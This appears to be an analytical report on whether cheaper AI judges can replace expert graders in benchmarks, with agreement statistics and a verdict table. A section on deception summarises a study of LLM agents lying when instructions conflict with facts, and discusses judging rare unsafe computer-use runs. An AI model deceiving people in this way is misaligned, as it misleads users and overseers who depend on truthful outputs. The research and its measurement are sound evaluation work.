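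The condition is easier to meet on newer, harder tests. *HyperBrowseComp* (Aji, Ramadhan and colleagues, 2026) has 423 questions in 13 languages, many of which require video, scanned documents or maps. The best model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, scored 31.7%, and a judge with 94% agreement would give label savings of a factor of 3.9. Each model graded its own answers against the correct one. Changing the judge moved scores by at most 0.8 points, and the researchers concluded that models did not noticeably favour their own answers. That is reassuring, but the comparison was between judges, not with experts, so it could miss mistakes that the judges share. False acceptances can also cancel false rejections in the total score.

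A person with the answer key can grade a short answer in seconds, so it is more useful to ask whether a judge could grade one without the key. One question in *HyperBrowseComp* starts from a video about a truck-driving game. The solver has to find the real street shown in the video, identify the bank there, and look up which of its divisions had the second-highest operating profit in 2010. The answer is "Wealth Management & Swiss Bank". Checking this answer is faster than solving the question. A judge could guess the bank from the division's name and check the figure in the bank's report. To confirm that it is the right bank, the judge would still have to find the video and the street, but it could easily skip that difficult step.

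A judge may also search poorly. The Decoder's *AI search agents often confirm what they already know* describes a study in which MiniMax M2.5 answered 44.5% of BrowseComp questions from memory. When the researchers gave it a search tool but removed the documents that supported the right answers, its score fell to 8.0%. Models seem to drop correct answers when a search doesn't confirm them. A judge that behaved the same way would reject correct answers whenever the evidence was hard to find, as it usually is on BrowseComp.

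### Judges with references, notes or rubrics

The best evidence for weaker judges comes from longer answers that somebody has already broken into points to check.

In *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (2026), GPT-4.1 graded agents that ran on the stronger GPT-5. The judge had grading notes that listed what the agent should achieve, and a majority vote over several runs decided each verdict. Its kappa with a human rater was between 0.84 and 0.92, which gives a label-saving factor of at least 3.4. These figures are somewhat generous because the researchers counted ambiguous cases as agreement.

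*TimeSage-EV* (2026), a benchmark for agents that analyse time-series data, reports a similar result. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a small and cheap model, and a person each graded the same 300 outputs from GPT-5.4 using the same reference.

| What the judge assessed | Agreement | Kappa | Minimum factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the output covers each key point | 94.5% | 0.882 | 4.5 |
| Whether each claim is faithful to the reference | 98.4% | 0.917 | 6.3 |
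| Quality | 76.0% | 0.665 | 1.8 |

The factors are rough because the formula assumes two verdicts and the judge chose among three to five. But the judge clearly did better on narrow questions about coverage and faithfulness than on quality. The agreement on faithfulness is less impressive than it looks, since its kappa implies that the most common verdict was right for about 89% of the claims.

A stronger judge adds little once the checks are this narrow. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) compared three judges with human labels on individual rubric items. DeepSeek V4 Flash, the cheapest, agreed with the humans on 96.9% of items, Claude Opus 5 on 97.3% and GPT-5.6 Sol on 95.5%. The saving in human labels depends on how many items the evaluated model gets right. With DeepSeek V4 Flash as the judge, the saving would be about 8-fold if half of the items are correct and about 3-fold if 90% are,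 assuming the judge wrongly passes as many items as it wrongly fails.

An older legal benchmark suggests that the reference matters more than the model that uses it. In *GREEKBARBENCH*, Chlapanis, Galanis and colleagues (2025) had lawyers mark the essential passages in model answers to Greek bar exam questions. They then measured how closely each AI judge's comparisons between models matched those of two lawyers, on a scale up to 1. With the plain model answer, GPT-4.1 scored 0.81 and the smaller GPT-4.1-mini 0.72. With the marked passages, both scored about 0.86. The even smaller GPT-4.1-nano fell from 0.54 to 0.37, so a judge still needs some ability to use the extra material.

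Agreement can also be much higher on rubric items than on whole answers. In *VADE* (2026), a set of finance and law tasks, two human reviewers graded 60 answers using the same reference analysis and evidence as the judge, without seeing its verdicts. They agreed with the judge on 96.7% of 632 items. But an answer passes only if every item passes, and the 21 disagreements changed the verdict on 11 answers, so agreement on whole answers was only 81.7%.

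The label-saving factor is about 2.4 for individual items and at most 1.7 for whole answers. Several new benchmarks require an answer to pass every item, including the long-document test GDP.pdf in the Intelligence Index. An evaluator who reports the share of items passed may save more labels than one who reports the share of perfect answers.

Grading short scientific answers is closer to plain matching. On Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert-level academic questions, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 65.0% with tools. The Intelligence Index grades this test with an AI judge that compares answers with the key. Such a judge can be worse at answering the questions than the model it grades. On *ATLAS* (2025), a similar test, gpt-oss-120B scored 21.7% itself and, as the judge, gave GPT-5 a score of 42.9%.

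Replacing ATLAS's judge with Qwen3-235B lowered the score of OpenAI's o3 by 5.3 points. In one case Qwen3 rejected 1.6 × 10² newtons where the key said 159.4, because it treated an allowed relative error as an absolute one. ATLAS does not compare either judge with experts. The score difference means the two judges disagree on at least 5.3% of o3's answers, so their error rates on o3's answers add up to at least 5.3%.

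*D3-Gym* (2026), which builds data-analysis tasks from real research, compared GPT-5.2's grades with those of one of the researchers. They agreed on 48 of 52 outputs, and the four disagreements were all false rejections by GPT-5.2. This gives a label-saving factor of about 3.7, but with so few outputs anything from about 2 to 12 is plausible.

### Tasks on which experts disagree

No judge can agree with experts much more often than the experts agree with each other. This limit matters most for professional work, where there may be several good answers.

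*PRBench* (2025) uses rubrics to grade answers to legal and financial questions. Its judge, o4-mini, graded answers from two stronger models, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The judge's average kappa with two experts was 0.603, and the experts' kappa with each other was 0.589. *PRBench* cites this as a reason to use the judge, and it does show that o4-mini agrees with an expert about as well as another expert does. But a kappa of 0.603 gives a label-saving factor of only about 1.6, and using a second expert instead would give about 1.5.

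*QuArch* (2025) makes the same argument about free-form answers on computer architecture, where a judge agreed with the expert consensus 89.4% of the time and two experts agreed with each other 90.9% of the time. Matching the experts is a reasonable standard if the evaluator would have accepted one expert's verdict as final. But it doesn't mean that the judge saves many labels or is as good as another expert, since a panel of different experts can average out their individual quirks, while a single judge repeats its own on every question.

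The most expensive recent evaluation of this kind is *EuroExec* (Arnal, Denfir and colleagues, 2026). Forty-seven experts wrote its 413 business problems, which are set in Europe and include, for example, a decision that needs approval from a German works council. Two experts graded each response, using a rubric and a checklist written for the question. The best model, Claude Fable 5, solved 56.9% of the problems, while expert-written answers had a 92.4% pass rate on a smaller set.

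The correlation between two experts' scores for the same response was 0.52 on the checklist and 0.29 on the rubric. If the experts' errors are independent, even a perfect judge could predict only the part of the score that the experts share, because the rest is one expert's opinion. The highest possible *R* is therefore the correlation itself, which limits label savings to a factor of 2.1 on the checklist and 1.4 on the rubric. Using the average of two experts' scores as the label raises the limits to 3.2 and 1.8, but each label then requires two expert scores.

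When Arnal and colleagues had DeepSeek V4-Pro grade all the responses, its rankings matched the experts' better than two experts' rankings matched each other. They consider this agreement misleading because the judge exaggerated the differences between models. On the checklist, the experts put Fable 5 ahead of GPT-5.5 by 3.5 points, while the judge put it ahead by 9.9.

HealthBench Professional, a medical benchmark on which Astra scored 63.4%, also uses an AI judge. OpenAI names GPT-5.4 as the grader for the Claude models in its comparison, so the judge is older and probably weaker than the best models it grades. Whether the judge beats the majority baseline depends on how often it agrees with doctors about individual answers.

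GDPval tests models on real work products from many occupations, and experts choose between a model's version and a professional's. These choices resemble Chatbot Arena votes, which are too unpredictable to allow large label savings.

### AI research and written proofs

*AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports OpenAI's claim that its agents complete 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours without human help. The agents did much worse on complex code for running models, failing 75% of tasks. At a 46% success rate, a judge that marked every attempt as a failure would be right 54% of the time. This majority baseline is close to the minimum of 50%, so a judge has a low baseline to beat. But the claim covers only tasks of a few hours with a defined result, and OpenAI says that people remain central to its research.

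Longer research is harder to judge. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents unpublished research questions from NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. The agents, running on Claude Opus 4.8, did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. Programs can check whether code runs and whether an experiment finishes, but judging whether the experiment answers the question takes someone who knows the subject.

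Two cases can't show how an AI judge would compare with the authors. A judge that rejected every piece of AI research would have agreed with the authors both times, and so would a very good judge. To tell the two judges apart, an evaluator needs enough work that experts accept, and there may not be much of it yet.

PaperBench makes the task more manageable by having agents reproduce published papers and a model grade their work against a detailed rubric. The papers' authors helped write the rubrics, so much of the expert work is already done. The *VADE* result is a warning for any version that requires every item to pass.

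On the written proofs in *Hard2Verify*, only GPT-5 got past the two-fold limit, and it had written some of those proofs itself.

### Deception and other unsafe behaviour

*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) tested whether agents lie when their instructions conflict with the facts. To choose a judge, the researchers had two people label 60 dialogues without seeing any judge's verdicts, and settled the prompt before labelling half of them. GPT-5.1 agreed with the human consensus 92.8% of the time, with a kappa of 0.815, which gives a factor of at least 3. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 was the only other model that met the researchers' standards, so a judge for this task may not need to be a frontier model.

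A sample chosen to test a judge usually contains many more lies than a real evaluation. Most safety tests measure behaviour that developers try hard to remove, and the majority baseline rises as they succeed. On OpenAI's internal test of unsafe computer use, where lower scores are better, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 22.0% and GPT-6 Astra scored 2.4%.

Suppose these are the shares of unsafe runs, and a judge catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 5% of safe runs. Its label-saving factor would be 3.2 for Sol and 1.3 for Astra. The judge would agree with the experts on 95% of Astra's runs, while one that called every run safe would agree on 97.6%.

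A random sample of 300 of Astra's runs would contain only about seven unsafe ones. It makes more sense to have experts label most of the flagged runs and a smaller random sample of the others, then weight the two groups to correct for their different sampling rates.

### The verdicts

The scores in the table are from 2026, and the agreement figures are from the studies above. A dash marks an entry without a comparable figure.

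| Evaluation | What checks answers now | Best score | Judge compared with experts | Is the judge weaker? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent tasks with grading notes | GPT-4.1 with notes | – | Kappa 0.84–0.92, factor at least 3.4 | Yes | Condition met |
| Coverage and faithfulness of written analyses | DeepSeek-V4-Flash with a reference | – | 94.5% and 98.4%, factor roughly 4 to 6 | Yes | Condition met |
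| Software (Terminal-Bench 4.0) | Tests | 57.9% | – | No judge | A program decides |
| Cyber (ExploitGym) | Running the exploit | 42.4% | – | No judge | A program decides |
| Computer use (OSWorld 2.0) | Mostly scripts | 72.6%, with partial credit | – | No judge | A program decides |
| Final-answer maths (FrontierMath Tier 4) | Script | 97.6% | – | No judge | A program decides |
| Hard-to-find facts (BrowseComp) | AI judge with the answer | 91.5% | – | Usually | Plausible but unmeasured |
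| Scientific short answers (Humanity's Last Exam) | AI judge with the answer | 65.0% | – | Often | Plausible but unmeasured |
| Health advice (HealthBench Professional) | GPT-5.4 | 63.4% | – | Probably | Plausible but unmeasured |
| Deception and unsafe behaviour | AI judge with the relevant facts | 2.4% unsafe | 92.8%, factor at least 3, less when lies are rare | Unclear | Plausible but unmeasured |
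| Law and finance (PRBench) | o4-mini with a rubric | 55.4% | Kappa 0.60, factor about 1.6 | Yes | Evidence against |
| Executive decisions (EuroExec) | Experts | 56.9% | Factor at most 2.1 on the checklist, with one expert per label | Probably | Evidence against |
| Written proofs | Experts or Lean | – | Factor 2.4 for the best judge, less for others | No for the best | Evidence against |
| AI research | Researchers | 46% of short tasks | – | – | Evidence against |

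The *PRBench* score comes from *A New Frontier of Self-Improving AIs* (2026) by Noeri, a company that sells models tuned to a customer's task. Noeri measured 55.4% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 66.0% for its own system. The table omits the 66.0% because Noeri's system had improved itself on this kind of task. The experiments on training against a judge showed that a judge's agreement on ordinary models may not carry over to a model optimized for the task.

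### Rows that could go the other way

**BrowseComp.** There is a good case that this evaluation meets the condition, since Claude Opus 5.5 was an almost perfect judge on the solar-cell questions when it had the answer key. But the small judges in that study made many more mistakes, and at a score of 91.5% a few extra mistakes remove most of the label savings. The answer matters little in practice, because the experts' work went into writing the questions and answers, and grading one more model by hand takes more patience than expertise.

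**Law.** *Beyond Case Law* (2026), another legal benchmark, gives a better result than *PRBench*. It uses questions with official answers and compares an AI judge with human raters on GPT-4o's answers. GPT-4o was right on 72.0% of the questions, and the judge agreed with the raters on 88.3%. The judge wrongly accepted 0.9% of all answers and wrongly rejected 10.8%, which gives a label-savings factor of 2.3.

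The judge was probably too strict with correct answers that left out some detail. If it treated a model that scores 90% the same way, its agreement would fall to about 86%, below the majority baseline, and its factor would fall to 1.5. The raters were two of the researchers, not lawyers. So the law rows depend on the kind of question, and a benchmark with official answers may move to "condition met" if someone tests a weaker judge on current models.

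**Long reports.** The table includes only coverage and faithfulness because the evidence on overall quality is weaker. In *A Tale of Two Graphs* (2026), reviewers endorsed 97.5% of an AI judge's scores on long research reports, though all five endorsed the judge on only 88.6% of the 254 criteria. They saw each score and the judge's reasoning before marking the score "reasonable" or "unreasonable". Two quite different scores can both be reasonable, and a person who has just read an argument for a score is more likely to accept it. These figures are therefore better evidence that the judge writes convincing explanations than that it would give the same score as an expert.

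**EuroExec.** The judge exaggerates differences, so there is good reason not to publish its raw scores, but a debiased estimate can still be used. If experts label a sample of each model's responses, the correction removes the average exaggeration for that model. The judge also ranked all six models in the same order as the experts, so an evaluator who needed only a rough ranking could have got one without 4,000 hours of expert work.

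The case against the judge rests on the disagreement between experts, which the correction can't remove. The question selection may also have made the judge look stricter than it would be elsewhere. Authors rewrote each question until an AI judge found that Claude Haiku 4.5 met at most 60% of the checklist, which took about 30 attempts on average. This process favours questions that AI judges grade too harshly. Consistent with this, DeepSeek V4-Pro gave every model a lower checklist score than the experts did.

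**AI research.** This evidence is the weakest in the table. The authors' rejections show that completed engineering doesn't reliably indicate a good result, which suggests that a judge would have to understand the research almost as well as they do. Testing a judge on 100 AI-written research results with expert verdicts could overturn this conclusion.

### Are the tasks that need experts the hardest to check?

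Many evaluators probably suspect that cheap judges work best on tasks that take experts the least time to grade, and the table supports this. Matching a short answer takes a person seconds, and judges can do it very accurately. Judges save few labels on *EuroExec* responses, which take an expert about 50 minutes each to grade, or on olympiad proofs, which take about two and a half hours each including review.

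Selection explains part of this. Benchmark developers usually choose tasks with a short answer or a test suite if they can, and hire experts to grade only when they can't. The tasks still graded by experts are therefore mostly those for which nobody found an easier check.

But the time an expert needs doesn't seem to be the main obstacle. The research reports in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* average 7,100 tokens, and the records of coding agents average 49,400 tokens, the length of a short book. Either would take an expert a long time to read. A judge can read them cheaply, and if someone has already written down what to look for, each check can be as narrow as those DeepSeek-V4-Flash did well in *TimeSage-EV*. Grading contest programs by hand would also be slow, yet a small judge saved more than half of the labels when it could demonstrate the failures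 it found.

A lack of agreed criteria is a much bigger problem. Experts can spend hours grading a business plan and still reach different verdicts, and no judge can predict which verdict a particular expert will reach. More careful instructions may help if the experts disagree because the checklist is vague. If they disagree because several answers are defensible, the evaluator can either accept a less precise score or average the verdicts of more experts, which makes the labels more expensive and the judge more useful.

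Flaws of omission are a problem in both proofs and AI research, but experts would agree about such a flaw once someone pointed it out. A better judge or a proof checker could eventually solve this problem, whereas better judges won't settle a disagreement between experts.

Models still get middling scores on many of the tasks that need experts, which counts against the suspicion. They score 56.9% on *EuroExec* and 63.4% on HealthBench Professional, for example, while they are close to the ceiling on BrowseComp and FrontierMath. Middling scores leave a judge more room to beat the majority baseline. For a model that scores between 55% and 65%, about 83% agreement with the experts is enough for a two-fold saving if the judge makes only false rejections. The *VADE* judge was already close to that, with 81.7% agreement on whole answers.
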